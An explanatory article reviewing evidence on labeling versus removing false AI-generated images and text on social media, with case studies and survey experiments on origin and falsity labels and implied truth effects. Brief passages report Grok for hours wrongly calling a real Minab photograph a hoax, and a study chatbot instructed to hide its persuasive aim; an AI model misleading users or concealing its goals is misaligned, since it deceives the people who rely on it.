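# Labeling versus removing AI-generated content known to be false

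## Three separate questions: is it AI-made, is it false, is it harmful

Labeling, downranking and removal are the main measures that social media platforms take against AI-made images, videos and text that they know to be false. Labeling leaves an item up with a visible notice. The notice can be an origin label, such as "AI-generated", which covers only how the item was made, or a falsity label, which marks the item as false or misleading whether or not AI made it. Downranking also leaves the item up but shows it to fewer people in the feed. Removal takes it off the platform.

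Labels for AI content have spread quickly. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all now apply them automatically, but to only some of what users post. Most evidence on the effects of labels comes from survey experiments, in which people judge posts on a test page, while most evidence on sharing comes from live platforms.

Choosing among the measures requires first working out what, if anything, is wrong with a post. On Monday, May 22, 2023, for example, a Twitter account named Bloomberg Feed, which had a blue check mark but no connection to the news company, published a picture of black smoke beside a large office building. The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023) gives the caption as "Large Explosion near The Pentagon Complex in Washington, D.C. - Initial Report."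 The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that another account shared the picture at 10:06 and that the American stock market had fallen by about a quarter of a percent by 10:10. Just before 10:30 the county fire department wrote that there had been no explosion, according to the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and stock prices recovered.

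Experts thought the fake picture of a Pentagon explosion was probably made with AI. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, pointed to grass that faded into concrete and to an irregular fence (Marcelo, 2023, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, Associated Press).

The fire department was able to say for certain whether the caption was true without studying the picture, because it knows whether there has been an explosion in its district.

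The damage is a separate question. The S&P 500 share index briefly fell 0.3%, and government bond and gold prices rose for a while. One market commentator told Marcelo that automated programs trade on headlines within milliseconds. If so, the words caused some of the damage, and an old photograph of a warehouse fire with the same caption might have caused as much.

Content can also be harmful even when its AI origin is disclosed. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of fabricated images used as evidence, describes a Chinese case in which someone published an invented video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The post carried an AI label, but the authorities detained the publisher anyway because the emergency was still false.

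### Four cases

The Pentagon post combined an AI picture with a false caption. Three other combinations matter as much for policy, and labels have different effects in each.

An AI picture can accompany a true report. On November 1, 2026, a Learjet crashed in Palm Beach, Florida, and a sharp picture of the wreck went viral, showing a missing wing, a bent tail and a bare engine. *AI-Enhanced Image NOT Actual Photo Of Learjet Crash In Florida* (Lead Stories, 2026) reports that the picture contained an invisible watermark that pointed to OpenAI's tools, and that real footage showed wings and engine. The picture gave false details of a real crash. *AI on the frontlines*, a survey of war fakes by the European Broadcasting Union, includes a graver example. After an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI image of a blood-spattered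 schoolbag.

An old, genuine photograph can carry a false caption. In March 2026, during the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, an X user posted a picture of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, supposedly on fire. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Summers (2026) traced it with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. The picture dated from 2015 and showed the tower in fog. Weyand (2026) reported for PolitiFact that another user that same week presented a video of a 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, China, as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Such miscaptioning is the most common kind of visual misinformation that X users flag, well ahead of edited and AI-made items.

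An obviously satirical AI picture, such as a comedy account's image of a prime minister riding a dinosaur to a summit, is literally false but harms nobody. However, it can be hard to tell whether satire is obvious. In October 2026 an X user posted an AI image of American soldiers shooting "reptilians", and Lead Stories published a full fact-check, *FAKE Image Of U.S. Troops Shooting 'Reptilians' Is NOT Real Photo* (2026), that included a search of government sources. People also share pictures outside the setting that made them harmless. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Man In Midair After Being Thrown From Goliath* (2026) traces a supposed news photograph of a roller-coaster accident in Georgia to a 2025 AI reel of invented theme-park collapses.

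| Case | What a viewer learns from an origin label | What a viewer learns from a falsity label |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture, false caption (the Pentagon) | This is not a photograph. Whether anything exploded stays open. | Nothing exploded. How someone made the picture stays open. |
| AI picture, true report (the Learjet) | This is not a photograph. A hasty viewer may conclude that no plane crashed. | Useful if the notice rejects only the picture; wrong if it seems to reject the crash. |
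| Old photograph, false caption (the Burj Khalifa) | Nothing, since the picture is not AI-made and a correct system leaves it unlabeled. | The tower is not burning, and the picture is from 2015. |
| Obvious satire | Something most viewers had already guessed. | A correction of a belief that hardly anyone held, until the picture loses its context. |

The table assumes that every label is correct and that viewers take it literally. Viewers may not, and whether an experiment can detect this depends on its design. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 simulated posts each, six for every pairing of AI or human-made image with true or false claim. For example, one human-made photograph came with a false story about an unknown species in Chernobyl, and one AI image came with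 a true report about Lady Gaga joining a television series. If they had used only false claims with AI images, they could not have distinguished better judgment from distrust of anything labeled. Several well-known label experiments have that limitation.

### What "known" means

An item counts as known to be false when someone with evidence about the event has shown the claim to be untrue and the platform has learned of it. Evidence about the file alone is not enough, as the Learjet picture shows. The parties who might know that a claim is false differ in what they can find out and how soon.

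The company whose AI system made an image can often recognise it afterwards. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks an uploaded file for C2PA metadata, a signed record of the file's history, and for SynthID, the sort of invisible watermark found in the Learjet picture. A positive result is strong evidence of origin, but a negative one means little because the tool detects only content from OpenAI's own systems, and only while a mark survives. These checks also can't show whether a caption is true. Whoever built the system behind the theme-park reel could not have known in 2025 that people would pass off a still from it as news a year later.

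Platforms see the file, the caption and the audience together, which puts them in a better position. Their record is patchy all the same. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI content with standard provenance marks to four platforms, and the platforms labeled 61% of the uploads. For posts already in circulation the researchers relied on expert annotators, and of the deepfakes that these experts identified, only 33% had a label from the platform. (A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media showing a person doing or saying something they did not; the researchers followed EU law, which also counts realistic fakes of places and events.)

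Where no mark survives, a platform can use software that guesses from the image itself whether it is AI-made. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. The best overall, Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI-made or AI-edited images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. The ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% on average and wrongly flagged 12%.

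Whether an error rate of 1.6% is tolerable depends on how rare AI-made images are. Suppose that one image in a hundred on a platform is AI-made. Out of 10,000 images, the best detector would flag about 60 of the 100 AI-made images and about 155 of the 9,900 genuine photographs, so roughly seven flags in ten would be wrong. Detectors also miss more of the newer AI-made images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that one detector, RINE, caught 75% of AI images from X dating from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025.

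Professional fact-checkers can determine whether a claim is true, which watermarks and detectors cannot, but it takes considerable work. In April 2026, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads shared a picture of a ruined American base in Kuwait. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared the buildings with satellite views of four bases, searched for earlier uses of the picture, and found a Google watermark. It noted that a watermark cannot show whether AI made a whole image or changed an existing one, but the base's impossible layout pointed to a complete invention. The fake was easier to believe because Iran had attacked a base in Kuwait days earlier, injuring 15 Americans. Some claims remain unresolved even after a check. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) established that a picture from a night of riots was AI-made,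 but the robbery it illustrated remained unconfirmed. A platform would have good grounds to label that post as AI-made, but not yet as false.

The person depicted usually knows, without any tools, whether they did what the content shows. But someone caught on a genuine recording has a strong motive to call it AI. Consent also complicates the matter. During the same war, the Israeli prime minister's official account posted a video of Benjamin Netanyahu addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The EBU survey describes the pictures as real and the voice as AI-made. The video is a deepfake by the usual definition, even though it came from Netanyahu's own office.

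Other users are numerous but slow to correct posts. On X, users can write corrections known as Community Notes, which appear under a post once enough raters of differing views agree on them. Chrysidis and colleagues found that, among noted posts, the median wait for a first note was 11.7 hours for AI images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned photographs. By comparison, the stock market reacted to the Pentagon picture in about four minutes. Crowds can also be confidently wrong. When news outlets published a real photograph of the destruction in Minab, users asked X's chatbot Grok about it, and for hours Grok replied that the picture was old and the reports were a hoax.

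A mark in the file tends to show early and with little effort that content is AI-made, whereas finding out that it is false tends to happen later and one item at a time. Much of the appeal of origin labels to platforms and lawmakers comes from this difference in effort, whatever effect the labels turn out to have.

### What the measures can change

Whether a measure works depends on which outcome one counts. For the Pentagon post, the obvious outcome is whether viewers believe there was an explosion. Others are whether they believe the picture is a real recording, whether they share the post, and how many people see it at all. If a post shows a person, viewers' attitude to that person is another outcome.

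People's beliefs about whether content is AI-made, their beliefs about the event it depicts, and the size of its audience can change separately. Someone who learns that the schoolbag is AI-made may still correctly believe that children died in Minab. Someone who knows a clip is fake may still share it because it is funny. A label cannot shrink the audience unless it also discourages sharing or the platform downranks the post. Downranking and removal shrink the audience but don't change what earlier viewers believe. Twitter suspended the false Bloomberg account, and the Russian state broadcaster RT deleted its own post of the fake Pentagon explosion picture, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). Neither step could reach people who had already seen the picture and moved on.

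Experiments support separating these questions. *It Works When It Works*, a pair of online experiments on political images, found that AI labels changed people's beliefs about an image's origin but did not affect whether they thought it was truthful or said they would engage with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for attitudes.

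To compare effects on such different outcomes, researchers express them in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of people's answers around the average. For a label, the calculation is

effect in SD = (average answer with the label − average answer without it) ÷ SD of the answers.

Suppose people rate on a five-point scale how likely it is that an event happened, and their answers have an SD of 1.2 points. An effect of −0.2 SD is then a drop of 0.24 points. This would happen, for example, if about a quarter of viewers moved down one step and the rest didn't change their answers. If the answers follow a bell curve and half of the unlabeled group leans towards belief, about 42% of the labeled group will. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of this size small.

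Small effects add up over a large audience, but they should be compared with the effects of other measures. If 100,000 people see an unlabeled post and half believe it, it has 50,000 believers. A label that lowers belief by 0.2 standard deviations would reduce that number to about 42,000. Halving the audience instead would reduce it to 25,000, with the same share of viewers believing the post. The halving is an arbitrary assumption, and both estimates assume that the platform acts before anyone has seen the post, which it rarely does.

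Measured effects of labels vary by outcome. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a second survey experiment in which 4,356 Americans each saw one post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label. Process-based labels described how the image was made, and harm-based labels described its potential to mislead. Together, the labels reduced the perceived credibility of the image by 0.34 SD, belief in the claim by 0.25 SD and intention to share the post by 0.11 SD. The estimated reduction in intention to comment or reply was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected some gap between belief and engagement, since people share things because they are interesting or entertaining as well as because they are accurate. The experiment recorded what participants said they would share, so a different kind of study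 is needed to find out what users do on a live platform.

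## Labels that state origin and labels that state falsity

Labeling a picture as AI-generated informs viewers that it isn't evidence for a claim, while labeling the claim as false informs them that the claim itself is wrong. The effect of a falsity label depends on how much viewers trust whoever attached it.

A little arithmetic shows how far each label ought to move a careful viewer. Express belief as odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new piece of evidence then multiplies the odds:

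new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false).

Suppose an AI-generated picture of a burning building has a caption reporting a fire. A viewer who read only the caption would put the chance of a fire at 30%, which is odds of about 0.43. If a seemingly real photograph is four times as likely to appear when the fire happened as when it didn't, seeing the picture raises the odds to about 1.7, a belief of 63%. An origin label that the viewer accepts cancels the factor of four, and belief returns to 30%. It should fall further only if the viewer reasons that people with a real fire to report usually have a real photograph. If AI pictures accompany false claims twice as often as true ones, belief drops to 18%.

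The effect of a falsity label depends on how reliable the viewer thinks the labeler is. If the viewer thinks fact-checkers are twenty times as likely to put "False" on a false claim as on a true one, the label lowers a 63% belief in the claim to 8%. If the viewer distrusts them and thinks they are three times as likely, belief falls only to 36%, so a distrusted falsity label lowers belief less than a trusted origin label does.

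These ratios are invented, but the reasoning suggests that in the experiments an origin label should matter most when the picture is the main evidence, and little for a written argument, which readers can weigh whoever wrote it.

### Different wordings on the same fakes

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two survey experiments in late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans each judged one post. The posts used existing pictures that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-made and misleading. One claim was that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while being arrested in New York, another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. To avoid harming participants, the researchers left out pictures of current wars, serious accusations against individuals and anything that might raise fears about national security, which would have ruled out the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon.

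Some participants saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a small banner under the picture. They first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then completed unrelated questionnaires about their moods or values before rating how much they believed the claim. The belief results therefore measure what people still believed a few minutes later, when the label was no longer visible.

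The October experiment, with 3,223 people and 14 posts, tested labels with wording that platforms and policymakers already used. The December experiment, with 29 posts, used labels built from two parts. One was a note on origin, either "generated using artificial intelligence" or the vaguer "edited or digitally altered". The other was a warning that the image "could mislead people". Participants saw one part, both or neither.

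| Experiment | Label | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 SD |
| October 2023 | "Artificial" | about −0.20 SD |
| October 2023 | "Manipulated" | −0.27 SD |
| October 2023 | "False" | −0.23 SD |
| December 2023 | AI-generated | about −0.23 SD |
| December 2023 | Altered | about −0.17 SD |
| December 2023 | Misleading | about −0.21 SD |
| December 2023 | Misleading and AI-generated | −0.34 SD |
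| December 2023 | Misleading and altered | −0.28 SD |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the researchers' published averages; the researchers reported the others themselves. Each has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1 standard deviations.

In October, wordings that cast doubt on the content tended to have stronger effects, as the arithmetic suggests. However, only "Manipulated" beat "AI-Generated" by more than chance would explain. "False" did better by 0.09 SD, which could be chance. In December, the plain AI label did about as well as the plain warning, and combining them gave the clearest gain. If half of the people who saw no label leaned towards belief and the answers followed a bell curve, about 44% would lean towards belief after the October "AI-Generated" label and about 37% after the combined December label.

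The combined label had an effect of 0.34 SD, less than the 0.44 SD expected if the separate effects of its two parts added up. The difference is within the margin of error, but it would make sense, since a viewer who has already dismissed the picture has less belief left for a warning to remove.

The origin label probably came so close to the falsity labels because the claims relied on their images. If the proof that Trump fought with police is a photograph of the fight, little evidence remains once the photograph is discredited. The December experiment, in which participants also rated the credibility of the image itself, offers some support for this. Mentioning AI lowered that rating by 0.23 SD on average, and warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.11 SD. Participants also drew conclusions about truth from the origin label. When asked how much each label had helped them judge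 whether the content was true, participants in December rated "AI-generated" above "Misleading", but in October they had rated it below every other label.

The AI label lowered intention to share by 0.04 SD in October and 0.07 SD in December, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The other three October labels all reduced it, by an average of about 0.19 SD when calculated backwards from the published figures. In December, the effects on engagement tended to be smaller and varied less between labels, and many were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that casting doubt on content discourages sharing, while stating its origin doesn't, therefore comes mostly from the October experiment.

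### Picture labels in Germany and the Netherlands

The wording of the labels explains much of why two European survey experiments, both from April 2025, appear to contradict the American one. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each post had happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 SD and the label "Misleading" by 0.28 SD. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general warning and don't process what it means.

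That may be right, but the study's design can't establish it. The small print under "Misleading" also stated that the post contained AI-made media. Both groups therefore learned that the media was AI-made, and their results would be just as similar if only that information had influenced their responses.

The Dutch experiment in *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a post, so it deliberately kept the content of the correction the same. The notice always stated both that the photo was AI-made and that the claim was misleading. Only its source varied, between an AI label, independent fact-checkers and a note from readers in the style of Community Notes. The researchers used Grok to make ten false pictures, five about climate change and five about immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands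 under water, and another showed refugees pitching tents in a public park. Each of the 1,018 participants looked at one post for at least twelve seconds.

Across both topics, none of the notices had a statistically significant effect. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the false claim was 3.07 without a notice, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-checkers' label and 2.69 with the readers' note. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels did little and suggest that people find it hard to stop seeing a picture as a direct record of reality.

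Those differences are 0.12, 0.16 and 0.19 SD, similar in size to several of the American effects. With about 250 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.18 SD to be distinguishable from chance. The Dutch result is therefore weak evidence that labels fail, because it fits a small real effect about as well as no effect. There was also limited belief to correct, since even people who saw no notice mostly disagreed with the claims.

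For the immigration pictures, the readers' note did significantly lower agreement, from 3.31 to 2.56. It also reduced the pictures' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views. Weikmann and colleagues think that these participants had more false belief to give up, and that a note from fellow readers provokes less resistance than a verdict from an institution. This comparison was one of many and involved only about 130 people per group, so it needs repeating before a platform relies on it. The note tested was also a standard sentence attributed to readers, whereas real Community Notes address the particular post and often link to evidence.

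### Labels on headlines and arguments

An origin label can lower belief in written content. In an early study, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two online survey experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and reduced people's willingness to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Participants did not take the label to mean "False".

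Altay and Gilardi's second experiment examined what people took the label "AI generated" to mean. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, the researchers gave participants different definitions, from AI only polishing the style to AI choosing the topic and writing the whole article. People were more skeptical only when they got the strongest definition or none at all. So without a definition, they assumed that no journalist had been involved, and their doubt was about how much care had gone into the text.

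Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested the effect of an AI label on 3,861 British adults. The study recruited them by randomly sampling postal addresses, so its results are more representative than those from the volunteer panels that most of these studies use. Participants read a mock BBC article about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

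*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, found that the labels had no effect even on perceived accuracy. In this 2024 survey experiment, 1,601 Americans read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

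On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of much more than 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also didn't change whether participants intended to share the messages. Of the participants who saw an author label, 92% believed it, so they had not ignored the labels.

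Gallegos and colleagues suggest that arguments built on evidence and logic persuade regardless of who offers them, and that a more personal style might be less persuasive under an AI label. Two features of the design also limit what the experiment can show about false content. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so a falsity label would have had nothing to flag. They had also chosen policies on which few people hold firm views, to give the messages room to persuade. The experiment still shows that an "AI-generated" label does not work as a warning against persuasion.

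In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on a campaign's behalf. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points when participants saw no notice and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and a permanent banner. The shift fell to 6.3 points with a different notice that also showed the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal.

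Few participants could have learned anything from the plain AI label, since at least 98% of every group, including those without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. In the odds formula, evidence that a person already has cannot change the odds again. Participants did learn something new from the instructions, and it bore directly on whether to trust what they were reading. That is closer to what a falsity label does, although a campaign's hidden aim is different from a false claim.

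### A label that helped false posts

A study from China found that AI labels had the opposite of their intended effect. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4 write short science posts based on rumors that China's official debunking platform had already refuted. The posts imitated the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, and either repeated the rumor or gave the correct information. In a survey experiment, 433 people each rated four true and four false posts about food safety and disease prevention. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

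The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones by about 0.71. Without notices, participants had rated the true posts about 0.84 points higher than the false ones. The notice eliminated that gap and, at least for these posts, people's ability to tell the two apart.

Lin and Zhang attribute this to a common assumption that machines are neutral and precise. The assumption may be stronger in China, where official accounts present AI as a mark of national progress. They argue that it makes a confident false post more credible, while a good explanation loses the warmth and authority of a human expert. Their data are partly consistent with this. For the food posts, the notice raised the credibility of false claims by about 1.4 points among people with fewer objections to AI and by about 0.7 points among people with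 more.

The size of the effect calls for caution. In a pretest, the researchers kept only false posts with average credibility between 1.5 and 2.5 and only true posts above 3.5. The false posts therefore had more room to rise than to fall, and the reverse held for the true ones. A notice that only made people less sure of their first impression would pull both towards the middle. This can't fully explain the result, because the false posts moved more than three times as far as the true ones. Participants may also have taken "was detected" as a sign that somebody had screened the post and found no problem more serious than AI authorship.

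Most of the other experiments suggest the opposite for false content, and this result is based on only eight short texts. It is still a serious warning for health information, where readers often can't check a claim and a notice about its origin may be their only cue.

### Wording, prominence and the feed

Several of these disagreements come from differences in what new information the labels gave people. Even small changes in wording matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how to credit AI content in social media feeds, cites an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-made news images. According to its summary, readers responded better when told that the image was used to protect someone's privacy than when told that it was used to save money, or told only that it was AI-made. Even with the privacy explanation, they trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

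Prominence varied just as widely. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner, which some participants admitted they had missed at first. Lin and Zhang put their notice in red above the text, while Wang and colleagues put theirs after the end of the article. People can't be influenced by a label they don't see, so the American experiments may understate the effect of a bolder design. But making a label more prominent is worthwhile only if it adds useful information. In the chatbot experiment, 98% of the people who saw the plain AI label remembered it, and it made no difference to them.

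The experimental setting could also make a label's effect look larger or smaller than it would be in a real feed. Wittenberg's and Weikmann's participants each studied a single post, so the label was given far more attention than it would get from someone scrolling. But a label may mean more when there are unlabeled items to compare it with. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb host profiles as the work of a person or of an AI. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of both kinds. A real feed is always a mixture, and its labels can also change how people see the unlabeled items.

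Origin labels may have weakened since Wittenberg and colleagues ran their experiments, when many Americans knew little about generative AI and "AI-generated" may have sounded more alarming than it does now. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation of generative AI beforehand reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests why familiarity might weaken origin labels further. As more people illustrate true reports with AI pictures, an AI picture becomes weaker evidence that the report is false. Viewers would still have reason to discount the picture as evidence, but less reason to doubt the caption. Falsity labels don't weaken in this way, although they depend on somebody checking each claim.

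### Stated intentions and actual behavior

All the findings on sharing in this section are based on what people told researchers they would do. Critics object that people answering a survey are not sharing in front of friends, risking their reputations or scrolling quickly through a feed. Wittenberg and colleagues expect survey answers to correlate with real behavior, as earlier research suggests, but concede that the answers may not reproduce everyday engagement. They also expect effects to be smaller on real platforms, where labels are easier to miss, and they call for tests in realistic feeds.

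Random assignment deals with part of the problem. If people exaggerate how often they share, they should do so with and without a label, so the difference between the groups survives. Random assignment doesn't help as much if a label changes how people want to look. Someone who sees "False" may tell a researcher that they would never share the post and then share it anyway with a joke. That would make falsity labels look more effective than they are, whereas the effect of the "AI-generated" label is tiny, so there is no such exaggeration to account for. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a possible bias in the other direction, because sharing something marked as misleading may damage a person's reputation. That would happen with real followers but not in a survey, so the survey might understate the effect.

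Survey evidence is divided on whether origin labels reduce willingness to share. In two survey experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that AI labels lowered willingness to share, including for true claims. Altay and Gilardi found the same for headlines, while Wittenberg and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues found no clear effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, that report lower engagement with AI-labeled content, and add that this could discourage people from disclosing that they used AI.

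Wittenberg and colleagues note that platforms also put origin labels on harmless and creative content, where they may want a label that informs viewers without reducing engagement. For misinformation, they recommend falsity wording or a combined label, and they suggest backing it up with demotion, removal or penalties for the accounts responsible.

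## What labels do to unlabeled and true content

Labels also change how people judge unlabeled posts. No platform can label everything, and viewers may assume that an unlabeled post was checked and nothing wrong was found. Psychologists use the term "implied truth effect" for cases where warnings on some items make people more likely to believe false items without warnings. Origin labels have a similar "implied authenticity effect", in which AI labels on some images make people more likely to take an unlabeled image for a real recording. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, an early overview of labeling methods, raised this possibility as an "implied un-manipulated effect".

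### Why a missing label is informative

Suppose that 60 of every 100 posts are real and 40 are fake. A platform labels a share c of the fakes and never labels a real post by mistake. The unlabeled posts are then the 60 real ones plus the 40(1 − c) fakes that the platform missed, so

chance that an unlabeled post is real = 60 ÷ (60 + 40(1 − c)).

If the platform labels nothing, a post has a 60% chance of being real. If it labels half of the fakes, an unlabeled post has a 75% chance of being real, and if it labels nine in ten, 94%. In the odds form used for labels themselves, a missing label multiplies the odds that a post is real by 1 ÷ (1 − c), where c is the share of fakes labeled. The formula works for falsity labels, where "real" means that the claim is true, and for origin labels, where it means that the image is a real recording.

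So trusting unlabeled posts more is sensible as long as people have roughly the right idea of c, the share of fakes that are labeled. Before any labeling, viewers in this example give each of the 40 fakes a 60% chance of being real, which amounts to believing 24 of them. If the platform labels half and viewers know it, they dismiss the 20 labeled fakes and give the other 20 a 75% chance, which amounts to believing 15. But if the platform labels only four fakes while viewers think it labels 90%, they give the remaining 36 a 94% chance, which amounts to believing about 34, ten more than with no labels. With this mix of posts, labels increase belief in fakes whenever actual coverage is less than 40% of the coverage viewers assume.

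Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and derived it from a more general model. In the model, a reader has a prior belief in a headline and estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they are wrong. Whatever these values are, a reader who follows the rules of probability lowers their belief in a headline that carries a warning and raises their belief in one that doesn't.

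The model also suggests a remedy, which is for fact-checkers to label the claims they find true as well as the ones they find false. An unlabeled post is then one that nobody has checked. If fact-checkers check the same share k of real and fake posts, 60(1 − k) real posts and 40(1 − k) fakes remain unlabeled, so the chance that an unlabeled post is real stays at 60% whatever k is.

### Warnings on some false headlines

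Pennycook and colleagues tested this with two survey experiments on political headlines. In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, each judged 12 true and 12 invented headlines formatted as Facebook posts. For some participants, six of the invented headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 presidential election.

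The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while headlines without a warning gained 0.011. The gain was about the same for true and false headlines, so participants got no better at telling which unwarned headlines were true. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

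Both effects were small, perhaps because Facebook's notice was easy to overlook. In the other experiment, in February 2019, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture and asked about sharing instead of accuracy. All 1,568 participants had said they were willing to share political content. The researchers told them the fact-checking site Snopes had checked three-quarters of the headlines, and explained what a stamp or a missing stamp would mean. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

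| Headlines that participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | about 41% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

The red "FALSE" stamp nearly halved people's willingness to share the headlines that carried it, but made them more willing to share false headlines that had not been stamped. Leaving a headline without a "FALSE" stamp increased people's willingness to share it about as much as stamping it "TRUE" did.

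In the group where the only stamp was "FALSE", participants could reasonably infer that an unstamped headline was probably true. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, compared with half of the headlines overall, and the researchers had told participants enough to work this out. The same inference made the four unstamped fakes more believable. In this group, 38.3% said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

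Adding "TRUE" stamps eliminated the boost to unstamped false headlines, as the model predicted, and only 16.0% of participants now thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. The effect even reversed slightly, which the model did not predict, and it reversed for true headlines too. Willingness to share an unstamped true headline fell from about 41% to 35.2%. An accurate story that fact-checkers haven't reached is therefore less likely to be shared in a feed with both stamps than in a feed with none.

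These are sharing intentions from a survey whose participants, unlike Facebook's users, knew how much had been checked. Pennycook and colleagues also point out that labels arrive late. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to attach its notice after fact-checkers had disputed an article. Until its label arrives, a false story circulates without a warning among others that already have one. Fact-checkers also tend to reserve warnings for outright inventions, so one-sided accounts of real events, or conspiracy theories assembled from true facts, may look more credible next to labeled stories.

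### The same effect with AI labels

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for an implied authenticity effect in a survey experiment with German Instagram users. In the groups that saw labels, only three randomly chosen images of the six made or altered with AI were labeled. One of the AI images showed Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. The real photographs came from news outlets' social media accounts.

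The label "AI-generated" lowered the ratings of labeled images by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether the event had happened. Seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabeled images by 0.019, or 0.057 SD (margin of error 0.014 to 0.100 SD). Pawelczyk and colleagues note that this spillover is about a fifth of the direct effect, compared with about a third for Pennycook's warnings.

Which images gained matters more than the average gain. Ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024, while ratings of unlabeled AI images rose by 0.011, an increase that could be due to chance. The study was too small to establish that the two gains differ, and the researchers call the evidence weak. If the pattern holds up, the implied authenticity effect would be mostly welcome, since a labeling policy ought to make people more confident in real photographs. The participants were also young (31 on average) and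 skilled with the internet, and the researchers worry that they learned little about the older users who may be most easily fooled.

The largest test, with 11,044 people, had a similar result. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labeling only some AI-made media made unlabeled content seem more authentic. This doesn't necessarily mean that people believed the unlabeled content's claims more.

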